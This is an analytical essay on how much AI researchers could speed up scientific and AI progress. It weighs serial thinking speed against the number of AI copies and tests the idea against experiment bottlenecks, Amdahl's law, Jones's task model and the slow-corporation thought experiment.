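MacAskill and Moorhouse test that assumption in a footnote. They suppose that AI researchers start with the work that is easiest to divide among them, so that the remaining work increasingly has to be done in sequence. Progress then grows with the logarithm of effort, as it does for copies that guess ahead. Ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that after accounting for that, a tenfold acceleration is no longer clearly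 within reach.

### What speed adds to the calculation

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on the quantity of thought. They assume that cheaper and more plentiful computing goes entirely into running more AI researchers. They mention that it could instead give each researcher more serial reasoning time, but their formula has no separate term for speed.

The rescaling argument shows how to add one. If research is all thought, thinkers who are *s* times faster multiply the whole right-hand side of the formula by *s*, with no exponent to shrink the gain:

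(dA/dt) / A = s · α · S^λ · A^(−β)

The table below shows solutions to this equation with MacAskill and Moorhouse's parameters. In each row, the workforce changes once, at the start, and the number of workers then grows by the usual 4 per cent a year. Progress is measured in years of progress at the usual rate.

| Change to the workforce | Progress in the first year | Progress in the first ten years |
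|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 5 years | 36 years |
| 10 times as fast | 9 years | 50 years |
| 100 times as many | 22 years | 83 years |
| 100 times as fast | 47 years | 119 years |

For pure thought, Nesov's claim that "decades pass in a year" is about right at a speedup of 100 times and somewhat too high at 10 times. It also applies only to the first year, since thinkers who are 100 times faster make 47 years of progress in that year but only 119 in the whole decade.

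The slowdown occurs because recruitment hasn't sped up along with thought. At a hundred times human speed, the workforce does a century of thinking in the first calendar year, but the number of thinkers rises by only 4 per cent. It would rise about fiftyfold over an ordinary century at 4 per cent a year. So the rescaling argument fails even in a field with no experiments. To keep up a tenfold pace, the workforce would have to grow by 40 per cent a year or, if its size were fixed, speed up by about 30 per cent a year.

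The same equation can be used to evaluate the trade-off Steinhardt described, in which an AI company replaces 125 copies of a model with one copy that runs 25 times faster. If λ is ¾, doing this across the whole AI workforce would cut progress by about a third. If λ is ½, progress would more than double. The two options are equal when λ is ⅔, which is well within the range of plausible values. A company could also use a mix, with fast copies for long chains of reasoning and many slow ones for work that divides easily.

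MacAskill and Moorhouse list speed among the special advantages of AI researchers, all of which they leave out of the calculation. They write that an AI could focus on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes. To fit even a thousand 80-year lifetimes into a decade, an AI would have to think 8,000 times faster than a person. On Steinhardt's scale, GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips thinks about 90 times faster than a person, enough to fit about eleven lifetimes into a decade.

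Numbers, like speed, cannot fully replace ability. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that if *S* simply adds up research effort, some number of first-year computer science students must be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four strong players.

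### The novelty bottleneck

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that new insights depend on one another and that adding AI agents cannot speed them up. The paper's formal model concerns people who direct AI systems. A task consists of *E* decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI does not know enough to infer what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check some of the output and correct mistakes. Each of these jobs grows in proportion to *E*, so a task twice as large needs twice as much human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but total human effort still grows with the size of the task until the AI can do the whole task alone.

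Liang applies this to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a "country of geniuses in a data center" could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90 per cent of scientific work were routine and 10 per cent were a chain of insights, AI agents that finished all the routine work instantly would make science at most ten times faster, because the chain would still take a tenth of the original time. This follows from Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. Liang argues that more agents would not shorten the chain, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before.

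The formal model does not establish that last claim. It treats decisions as roughly independent, which means several people can share them. When Liang extends the model to teams, the time a project takes grows only with the square root of the project's size. The idea that insights form a chain is a further claim about how discovery works. It is plausible for a long proof or a new theory, but less so for a search through thousands of candidate drugs. The split between 90 and 10 per cent is also only illustrative.

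Even if the claim is right, faster thinking avoids the limit. Liang accepts that an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could compress a year of serial insight into a few days, and that the gain would come from "clock speed, not parallelism". The tenfold cap holds only while successive insights come at human speed. The novelty bottleneck is therefore a serious objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who rely on the number of AI researchers, but it supports Nesov's view that serial speed is what matters.

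Faster AI can shorten the chain of insights only if the AI makes the judgments itself. In Liang's model, people decide what they want and judge the results, so every novel step requires a human judgment. If a project needs 50 such judgments in sequence and each takes a person a day, it will last at least 50 days, however fast the AI works in between.

Liang names several developments that would break the model, including AI that learns during a task and AI that can verify its own new results. Liang considers the second plausible in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and AI has since produced important results there. The results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force. Liang's broader expectation, in March 2026, that AI would be "mediocre at pushing the frontier" already looks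 wrong for mathematics. The model's assumptions are more likely to hold in strategy, design and other work that depends on human judgment.

### Where more AI thinkers would come from

The table shows that the effect of a one-time increase in speed or numbers fades. Tadepalli models the case where AI research keeps enlarging the AI workforce while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed.

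In this model, better software helps research through gains in capability, which let AI do a larger share of research tasks, and gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do. Tadepalli compares gains in efficiency to population growth, because they increase the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support. Without them, the AI workforce would stay the same size and could not sustain exponential growth as ideas get harder to find. Gains in capability alone would only spread the same computing power over more tasks. Gains in efficiency alone are not enough, because tasks that only people can do would increasingly hold up research.

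Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all AI research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Whether the process would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research. If the return is above 1, doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, and each round of progress leads to a larger one. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by that of research labour, 0.86, and gets a return of 1.07, but the 95 per cent range is 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding return for capability is 3.45. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, but Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

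Chan and colleagues use somewhat higher estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if returns stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Tadepalli's result is so finely balanced that faster serial thinking could change it. The return of 1.07 includes the discount for duplicated effort, because the model treats efficiency gains as more AI labour. If the gains came entirely as faster thinking, the discount would not apply, and with λ at ¾ the return would rise to about 1.4. Real gains would probably fall between these cases, because smaller models also run faster, so a smaller model that is equally capable gives a company both more copies and quicker ones. The difference between 1.07 and 1.4 is small compared with the uncertainty about how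 fast efficiency is improving, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for their experiments.

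## Experiments and other steps that thinking does not shorten

Cells take time to grow and metal takes time to cool, however quickly the researcher waiting for them can think. The calculations above treated research as thought alone. Premise 4 says that the other steps do not hold the gain back, and the usual way to test it is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. If a fraction *f* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

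speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

However large *s* becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, making it 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would leave an hour of shopping, so faster travel can never make the trip more than three times as fast.

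Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* applies the formula to research. If AI does 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.65 times faster. In commercial aviation, where Duraisamy guesses that AI could help with 30 per cent of what slows progress, perfect AI would give a speedup of about 1.4. These shares are illustrative, not measured. By the same formula, fitting a century of research into a decade requires that thinking now take up at least 90 per cent of the time, even if AI makes it instantaneous. Fitting a century into a year requires at least 99 per cent.

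Amdahl's law describes one job of fixed size. Liang contrasts it with Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply based on the fact that extra processors can take on more work in the same time. A laboratory with plenty of AI researchers could start a hundred drug projects while it waited for results from the first. It would produce many more drugs each year, even though no single drug would arrive sooner. Amdahl's law therefore limits how soon a result can come, but it limits the pace of discovery only where later work has to wait for earlier results.

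### The engine example

In the thread under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one of Nesov's opponents gave the example of an AI trying to build a better engine. The AI studies all the data people have recorded about engines, writes a simulator and tests many designs in it. Some uncertainty remains, so it still has to build and run real engines.

Suppose the AI does a decade's worth of design in a day and produces 1,000 candidate engines. Factories make all of them at once, which takes a month because casting and machining are slow. Accelerated life testing takes another month. The engines run hot and under extreme load, so a few weeks of testing cause several years' worth of wear. The AI learns from the results and starts again. After ten rounds, or about 20 months, it has a reliable engine.

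People would have needed 100 years for the design work alone. The commenter put the gain at 50 times, but the figures give about 60. In the table below, the speed of thought varies, and the human total includes the same 20 months of building and testing.

| Speed of thought | Design (months) | Building and testing (months) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,200 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 times human | 120 | 20 | 9 |
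| 100 times human | 12 | 20 | 38 |
| A decade in a day | 0.3 | 20 | 60 |
| Instant | 0 | 20 | 61 |

Once the AI does a decade of thinking in a day, thinking even faster saves almost no time. The commenter used the example against talk of millionfold speedups, and it works well there. It is a much weaker argument against the speedup of 10 to 100 times that Nesov expected on existing hardware. At ten times human speed, the AI would still spend most of the project designing, so a further speedup would save a lot of time.

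The result also depends on how much thought each round needs. If people needed only one year of design per round instead of ten, instant thought would make the project only seven times faster. Cutting the number of rounds matters more once thought is fast. The commenter allowed that a very capable AI might need three prototypes instead of ten, which would reduce the 20 months to six and raise the speedup to about 200 times.

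### Minimum durations and scarce inputs

Research steps can be slow for two reasons that people often confuse. Some steps have a minimum duration. A cell culture that takes two weeks to grow will still take two weeks if the laboratory buys ten more incubators. Other steps are slow because something is in short supply, such as laboratory space, computing power or a specialist's attention, and more money can usually buy more of it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a tenfold budget would bring the first result sooner.

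The COVID-19 vaccines involved both kinds of waiting. In January 2020, the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Regulators in the United States authorised it for emergency use that December, so an instant designer would have saved two days out of eleven months. (Two days were enough only because researchers had already spent decades on the method.)

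At least six weeks of the wait were unavoidable, because volunteers received two doses four weeks apart and the main trial counted infections from two weeks after the second. The trial also had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease, which would have taken about half as long with twice as many volunteers. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* says that the mRNA vaccines took nine months to win approval and arguably should have taken about two. Two months is not much longer than the six-week minimum.

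Making chips also takes a minimum amount of time. Google took 15 months to design, check, build and install its first Tensor Processing Unit, a processor for neural networks, and that was quick for the industry. Nesov's opponent called AI processors an extreme case because fabrication alone takes months. A second factory would double the number of chips but would not deliver the first chip any sooner. If fabrication takes three months, a designer who learns from each version before starting the next can try at most four versions a year.

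Most of the time peer review takes is spent waiting. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. Ethics approval took between 50 and 138 days on average. Journals and universities could remove most of this waiting if they chose to, and AI reviewers would make that easier.

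Hebenstreit and colleagues build the distinction into a simple model:

total time = compressible time / acceleration + non-compressible time

Their example is a three-year biomedical project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are taken up by biological processes that nobody can speed up. If AI makes only the mental work 100 times faster, the project takes about a year, a third of the original time. If robots also do the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, it takes 3.6 months. The fixed three months then make up 83 per cent of the project, up from 8 per cent, so speeding up the rest even more saves little time.

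Of the eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted, seven thought a 25-fold acceleration of laboratory work was an overestimate. The researchers' own projects had taken six years on average, and they attributed 52 months of that to mental work, including writing and publication. By those estimates, if mental work took no time and laboratory work continued at its present pace, a project would be about 3.6 times faster.

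Shortages of other inputs can also hold research back for years, because laboratories and chip factories take time to build. The economist Charles Jones and others have modelled how much a shortage slows research when thinking is abundant, which depends on how far thinking can replace the missing input.

### Kelly and Amodei on the limits of intelligence

In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, objected to what he called "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing in February 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. He argued that no AI could get from past experiments on nuclear fission to working nuclear fusion in a day just by thinking about them, and that no amount of thought would reveal how cells age. Experiments on living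 things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism has its own pace.

Kelly was arguing against a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours and has molecular machines built within days. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since learned to predict protein structures quickly, without a new experiment for each one. But it learned from structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory over decades, which Duraisamy estimates took roughly 100,000 PhD-years. Kelly also accepted that AI would speed up discovery, and he hoped the speedup would be significant. His argument rules out an overnight transformation, but not a century of progress in ten years, which would leave time for many experiments.

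Amodei gives a more detailed list of five limits on the returns to intelligence. The first is the speed of the outside world. Animals, hardware and other people can only go so fast, and experiments often have to be done one after another. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. The third is complexity, since even a brilliant forecaster can predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than an ordinary one. The fourth is laws, customs and people's unwillingness to change, and the fifth is the laws of physics.

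Only the first of these limits is purely a matter of waiting. A larger particle accelerator would relieve the shortage of data but would take years to build. Neither time nor money makes a chaotic system predictable. Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many of these limits eventually, for example by developing cell experiments that replace animal experiments.

He forecasts up to a century of biological progress in 5 to 10 years and is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time. But he is very sceptical that 100 years could fit into one, even though both would mean progress at least a hundred times faster than usual. These views are compatible because he believes in a fixed delay, with a great deal of work going on in parallel. Suppose that a chain of experiments takes three years whatever anyone does. Nothing that depends on it can arrive in the first year, but ten years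 leave time for three such chains in a row, each with thousands of projects alongside it.

Amodei also doubts that experiments are the main constraint on biology today. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He thinks many similar discoveries could be made now if someone saw the connection. The example is persuasive, but he chose it with hindsight, and biologists needed years of laboratory work in between to learn how CRISPR works.

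### Doing fewer experiments

A fast thinker can use its spare time to choose experiments more carefully. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews laboratories in which software picks each experiment and robots carry it out. The software typically needed a sixth as many experiments as the method it was compared with to reach the same result, and the reported reductions ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold.

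Most of these comparisons were with random search, which no competent chemist uses. In one simulated search for the best temperature for a synthesis, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. In a harder problem with ten variables, 50 expert chemists got better yields than the software over the first five experiments but had fallen behind by the fifteenth. The software found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them.

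Running fewer experiments saves calendar time only if the experiments would otherwise have run one after another. A laboratory that can run 60 week-long experiments at once gets all its results in a week. If software cuts the number to ten by using each result to select the next experiment, the search takes ten weeks. Careful selection is most valuable when equipment is too scarce to run many experiments at once.

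In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to designing the most useful ones and analysing their results. They also expect companies to build more equipment and to move people into laboratory work directed by AI scientists, until robots can take over. To allow for delays from experiments and equipment, they assume that a century of progress in a decade would take a 10,000-fold increase in research effort instead of a 1,000-fold one. That allowance is a guess, and it assumes that extra thought can always make up for time spent waiting. In the engine example, ten thousand times as much thought would still leave 20 months of building and testing unless it also reduced the number of rounds.

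Sometimes existing data make an experiment unnecessary. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919, but careful thinkers did not need to wait for that test, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. This works when the existing data contain the answer. Nesov's opponent thought that published biology often does not contain it, because laboratories describe their methods vaguely, copy figures by hand and leave failed experiments unpublished.

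Engineers can also build something that works whichever theory is true. The same page gives the example of GPS satellites that could keep time with or without Einstein's corrections. This approach avoids the need for a test when there are two possibilities, but it is impractical when there are thousands, as in the search for a drug.

### Making the wait shorter

Unlike those methods, a few others do make slow experiments faster. Accelerated life testing produces years of engine wear in a month, which the 20-month estimate already includes. Hebenstreit and colleagues mention an automated materials laboratory that reportedly cut the time for sintering, or fusing a powder with heat, from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing, so that trials of anti-ageing drugs would not have to last decades. Researchers would first have to establish that such a marker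 predicts how long people live. Any substitute test carries a similar risk of misleading researchers. Engine tests that use heat and heavy loads, for example, may miss faults that appear only with age.

Many large laboratory speedups come from running more experiments at once. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. Done by hand at half a day each, the experiments would have taken nearly a year. Throughput rose about fortyfold, but the chemical reactions did not necessarily run any faster.

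*If Anyone Builds It* offers the Human Genome Project as a model of how intelligent people remove bottlenecks. The project was planned to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. *If Anyone Builds It* says that researchers used better methods and equipment to map most of the genome in the last two years. That timing is not quite right, because the project had already drafted about 90 per cent of the genome by June 2000, almost three years before it ended. Still, most of that draft came from little more than a year of intensive sequencing, so the work did accelerate sharply.

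The bottleneck in this case was sequencing capacity. A genome divides into millions of fragments that machines can read at the same time, and no fragment takes years to read. More and better machines were therefore enough. The example is good evidence that ingenuity and money can relieve a shortage, but it is little evidence that they can shorten a trial in which doctors must follow patients for five years. Even with all the improvements, the project took 13 years instead of 15.

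Some of the delay in drug trials comes from finding suitable patients. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could shorten recruitment by screening health records. Treatment and observation would still take the same amount of time.

### The dispute over simulation and programmable cells

Nesov replied to the engine example that a good enough simulator could run any test, making most physical tests unnecessary. He argued that an AI that thinks a few hundred times faster than people could write far better simulation software than they can. It would still need some experiments, but only to improve the simulator, and each one would help with every later design. His opponent answered that mammalian cells take hours to weeks to grow complex structures, so even collecting the data would be slow.

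They also disagreed about the speed of the simulations. The opponent argued that hardware that made AI think faster would not help much, because simulations already run on supercomputers, and specialised chips might make them only ten times faster. Nesov expected the gain to come from shortcuts that predict what a system will do without calculating every detail.

Detailed simulation of living things is still very slow. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the full life cycle of a bacterium that has only a minimal set of genes. University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that the 105-minute cycle took six days of computer time. The simulation ran about 80 times slower than the cell, even with one graphics processor used only to simulate the copying of the chromosome.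 Watching a real cell would be a faster way to find out whether it divides, but the simulation shows every molecule in the model, and many copies can run at once.

AlphaFold supports Nesov's point about shortcuts, because it predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds. But someone has to check that a shortcut works. Kelly wrote in 2008 that computers could speed up a model of a cell many times over, but that scientists would have to test the model at the pace of real cells.

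Nesov also suggested choosing technologies that avoid slow steps. The opponent had listed concrete that must cure and paint that must dry, and Nesov replied that "you don't need to wait for paint to dry if you don't use paint." He proposed that a fast AI concentrate on programmable cells, which would grow and change shape on command. The experiments would be tiny, and the AI could design the cells to be predictable, unlike natural organisms. Growth could then be quick, since fruit flies can double their total mass every two days. Once the cells worked, they could build whatever else the AI needed.

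The opponent objected that nobody has programmable cells and that thousands of years of thought would not produce them without experiments. Nesov thought that existing biotechnology could make the first ones if the AI had a design. He said the disagreement depended on whether a few months of data from today's laboratories would be enough to build the simulators, given centuries of thought about what to measure. Neither had evidence on that. Nesov called the proposal exploratory engineering, not a forecast.

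MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same idea to research as a whole. They argue that the slowest fields do not set the average pace, so a century of progress could come in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced fast enough. This supports a claim about total discovery per year, if one accepts that more progress in mathematics can make up for less in medicine. It does not help someone who wants a particular result, such as a cure for cancer, which would still need trials in patients.

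## How strong the bottlenecks in research are

Laboratories can use money saved on analysis to pay for extra experiments, so the slow part of their work is less fixed than in Amdahl's law. How much this helps depends on how well plentiful work of one kind can substitute for scarce work of another, which economists have tried to estimate.

### Jones's model

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones models the research in a field as many small tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, where "machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. In this model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and a parameter θ (theta) that sets the strength of the bottlenecks.

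Write *Z* for whatever the research is meant to improve, such as survival from a certain cancer, and *r* for the output of each task. The rate of progress is

dZ/dt = ζ · Z^φ · (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here ζ is a constant, and φ allows progress to get easier or harder as *Z* rises. The rest of the formula averages the task outputs, and θ determines the type of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so twice as much theory could make up for having no experiments. At θ = 0 it is the geometric mean. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/*r*. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the lowest task output. Jones assumes that θ is negative, so progress stops if any task goes completely undone.

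In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) used cancer research as an example. If a project has an output of 1 at every task and then becomes infinitely good at half of them, the ordinary average of its outputs is infinite, but the harmonic average is 2.

In the model, a laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks so as to make progress as fast as possible. About two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes on people, so Jones sets the machines' share, *x*, at one third. If machines become *k* times as productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

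[1 − x · (1 − k^(−b))]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

At θ = −1, *b* is ½ and the outer exponent is −2, so infinitely productive machines would multiply the rate of progress by (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Much of the one-third share assigned to machines pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, *x* falls to one sixth and the limit falls to a factor of 1.44.

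AI can also take over work that people do now. If people keep a fraction ρ of their present tasks and machines do everything else infinitely well, progress speeds up by

[ρ · (1 − x)]^(−1/b)

When AI takes over 25 per cent of human research tasks, ρ is ¾ and the largest possible gain is fourfold. At 90 per cent, the largest possible gain is 225-fold. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over about half of the tasks, however good it is at them.

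Past that threshold, the productivity required of AI falls sharply as it takes over more tasks. Jones calculates that machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as they are now if they took over 60 per cent of the tasks people now do, but only about 10 times as productive if they took over 80 per cent. These figures assume that machines already do half of all research tasks on a third of the budget. With θ = −1, this implies that they already produce four times as much per dollar as people. If machines did every task at their current productivity, progress would be 2.25 times as fast.

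### Moving the money that machines save

Infinitely good machines remove a third of the cost of research, so Amdahl's law would suggest a gain of 1.5 times. The model gives a gain of 2.25 times because the laboratory then puts the savings back into research.

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on machine tasks and $2 million on people. At θ = −1, each task slows progress in proportion to what the laboratory spends on it. Making the machine tasks free and instant therefore removes a third of the slowdown, and progress goes 1/(2/3) = 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend the spare $1 million on more people, which raises output on human tasks by 50 per cent and speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25.

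The same squaring applies to all of Jones's limits at θ = −1.

| What AI does infinitely well | Limit if spending on the other tasks stays fixed | Limit if the savings go to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 3 | 9 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 15 | 225 |

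If researchers could not use the savings to get more of the remaining work done, a tenfold gain would require AI to take over 85 per cent of human tasks instead of about half.

The right-hand column therefore applies only where the remaining tasks are limited by resources and not by how long they take. Jones's model has no minimum durations. A drug trial that takes up half of a project's calendar time but only 5 per cent of its budget counts for 5 per cent in the model, and spending more on it always produces more output. That is a reasonable way to estimate how many trials a laboratory finishes each year, but it gives badly wrong estimates of how soon the first one ends.

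Some of the model's other simplifications make the gains look larger. In the model, progress rises in direct proportion to the budget, with no discount for duplicated effort. With the discount that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, the 2.25 figure falls to about 1.8. Wages in the model are also fixed, but in reality they would rise if every laboratory tried to hire more bench scientists at once. The economist Bronwyn Hall, whose comments Jones discusses, points out that new tools can create new human tasks. In particle physics, computers transformed some of the most important work, but people still do a large share of the rest.

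The model measures what machines produce per dollar. A chip that runs an AI ten times faster at ten times the price would not change the model's results, so Nesov's serial speed matters here only if it makes thinking cheaper. All the multiples also describe initial gains, and Jones expects later gains to be smaller in fields where ideas get harder to find.

### The evidence for a value near −1

The main statistical evidence comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones's *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019). They examined how researchers' individual records combine when they work in teams, in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below 0 in every field and about −1 in the median one. A team's impact was therefore closer to that of its weaker members than an ordinary average would be.

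The evidence is extensive, but the study varied the people in a team, whereas the argument about AI concerns what happens when thinking becomes plentiful and experiments don't. Jones acknowledges this difference and argues that the same principles apply. Some of the pattern may also have a simpler explanation, since an eminent scientist who publishes with a much less successful one is often supervising a student's project.

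Jones also suggests asking whether a mistake in one task can ruin the whole project, a test that needs no statistics. For example, a rocket with a thousand perfect parts won't fly without an engine. Such failures support a θ of 0 or below, but they can't show whether it is 0 or −1. That difference is very large in the model, because at θ = 0 there is no limit to what better machines can do.

Jones's examples from the history of research are more useful for distinguishing the two. He would need a lifetime to invert the matrix for one large regression by hand. His computer does it in a minute, which is roughly five million times faster if a lifetime means a 40-year career. Statistical software is central to economics, yet Jones sees no sudden jump in how fast economists have come to understand the economy. They still struggle to find the right data, a convincing way to identify causes, and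 theories that fit the results. In his 2026 talk, Jones admitted that it is hard to know how to measure the pace of understanding.

What the example shows also depends on how much of research spending went on calculation before computers. No economist spent a lifetime on one matrix. If calculation had taken up 1 per cent of spending, making it five million times more productive would have sped up economics by about 17 per cent even at θ = 0, which nobody would have noticed. If it had taken up 20 per cent, economics would have sped up about 22 times at θ = 0 but only 1.6 times at θ = −1. The lack of a visible jump is therefore good evidence for strong bottlenecks only if calculation was a substantial part of the work.

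AlphaFold shows that a very large gain on one task can speed up a longer process by much less. To design a cancer drug, researchers must identify the mutation behind the disease, work out the structure of the protein involved, and learn how chemical changes inside the cell alter what the protein does. They must then find a compound that disrupts the protein's effects without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold provides the basic structure. Jones thinks this helps, but nowhere near enough to find cancer drugs ten times faster.

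He is probably right about the tenfold gain, though the record is still short. In 2021, DeepMind published the version of AlphaFold that made accurate predictions routine. New drugs commonly take a decade or more to reach patients, so even a large effect would barely show in drug approvals yet.

Jones thinks superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, but only modestly in drug development or particle physics. In his talk, he named machine-learning algorithms as a likely place for AI's biggest effects, because researchers do all of that work on computers.

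### The case for weaker bottlenecks

People who expect a large acceleration often assume that θ is 0. In one version of their formula in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse set research effort equal to C^0.7 · P^0.3, where *C* is cognitive labour and *P* is physical inputs. They take the 0.7 from labour's share of American research spending. Economists call this kind of product a Cobb–Douglas function, and it is the θ = 0 case.

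Their scenario of a century of progress in a decade required about 620 times as much research effort. If the physical inputs stayed fixed, cognitive labour would have to grow about 9,800-fold, close to the 10,000-fold increase they allow for. With the same shares and θ = −1, no amount of cognitive labour would raise research effort more than 3.3-fold unless the physical inputs also grew. Their conclusion therefore depends far more on θ than on whether AI labour grows 10,000-fold or 10-million-fold.

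Using spending shares to set the exponents doesn't justify the choice of θ. Labour's share measures how much a little more thinking would add today, and it would be 70 per cent under either value.

The better argument for weak bottlenecks is that research has no fixed list of tasks. Scientists with plenty of time to think can redesign experiments or do without them. Experiments would look indispensable to a statistician who counts current tasks, even if researchers could manage with far fewer after a few years of adjustment. How many they could do without is an open question. The most detailed arguments about it concern AI research, where the scarce input is computing power for experiments.

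### The slow corporation

In their post on slow corporations, Greenblatt and Lifland start from the opposite case, a company with far less time to think. Their three imaginary companies use the same total computing, equal to 10 million years of work by one H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
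| Their quality | Today's median | Today's mix, after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times faster than people. They do 50 years of thinking in each calendar year, so their computers seem 50 times slower to them.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should beat NormalCorp by a similar factor, at least 10 and perhaps 20. People who expect little from automated researchers should either think SlowCorp would do fairly well or explain why more thinking stops helping at about the amount AI companies have now.

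Strong bottlenecks provide such an explanation. If progress is a harmonic average of thinking and computing, with equal weights, a tenth of the thinking would make progress 5.5 times slower, but ten times the thinking would make it only 1.8 times faster. The post gives the example of a wheat farm, which would lose much of its crop with 100 times less water but gain little from 100 times more. A company that balances its spending between researchers and chips should be near the point where this asymmetry begins.

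Greenblatt doubts that the balance is so delicate. The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 or so years after AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and extra computing power stayed useful throughout. Companies also never chose the present speed of thought as the best value for money, because they can't hire employees who think 50 times faster. He imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do. NormalCorp would seem as fanciful to them as the automated company does to us, and they could give all the same reasons for expecting little from it.

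The alien example is a good answer to anyone who assumes that human speed is enough, but it is weaker against someone with measurements. If the aliens could measure how much an extra researcher and an extra chip each added to their progress, they might well find that a lack of thinking was slowing them down. Greenblatt accepts that experiments of this kind could settle the question.

### Objections from the comments

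The most substantial objection in the comments was that the ten-million-fold growth in computing is the wrong thing to count, because AI research needs experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew along with the computing supply, so the number of such experiments a company could run did not rise ten-million-fold. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models or taught models to use tools by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that was too weak to learn either skill. Another commenter guessed that developers usually show that a new training method works at a scale within a factor of 100 of the final one.

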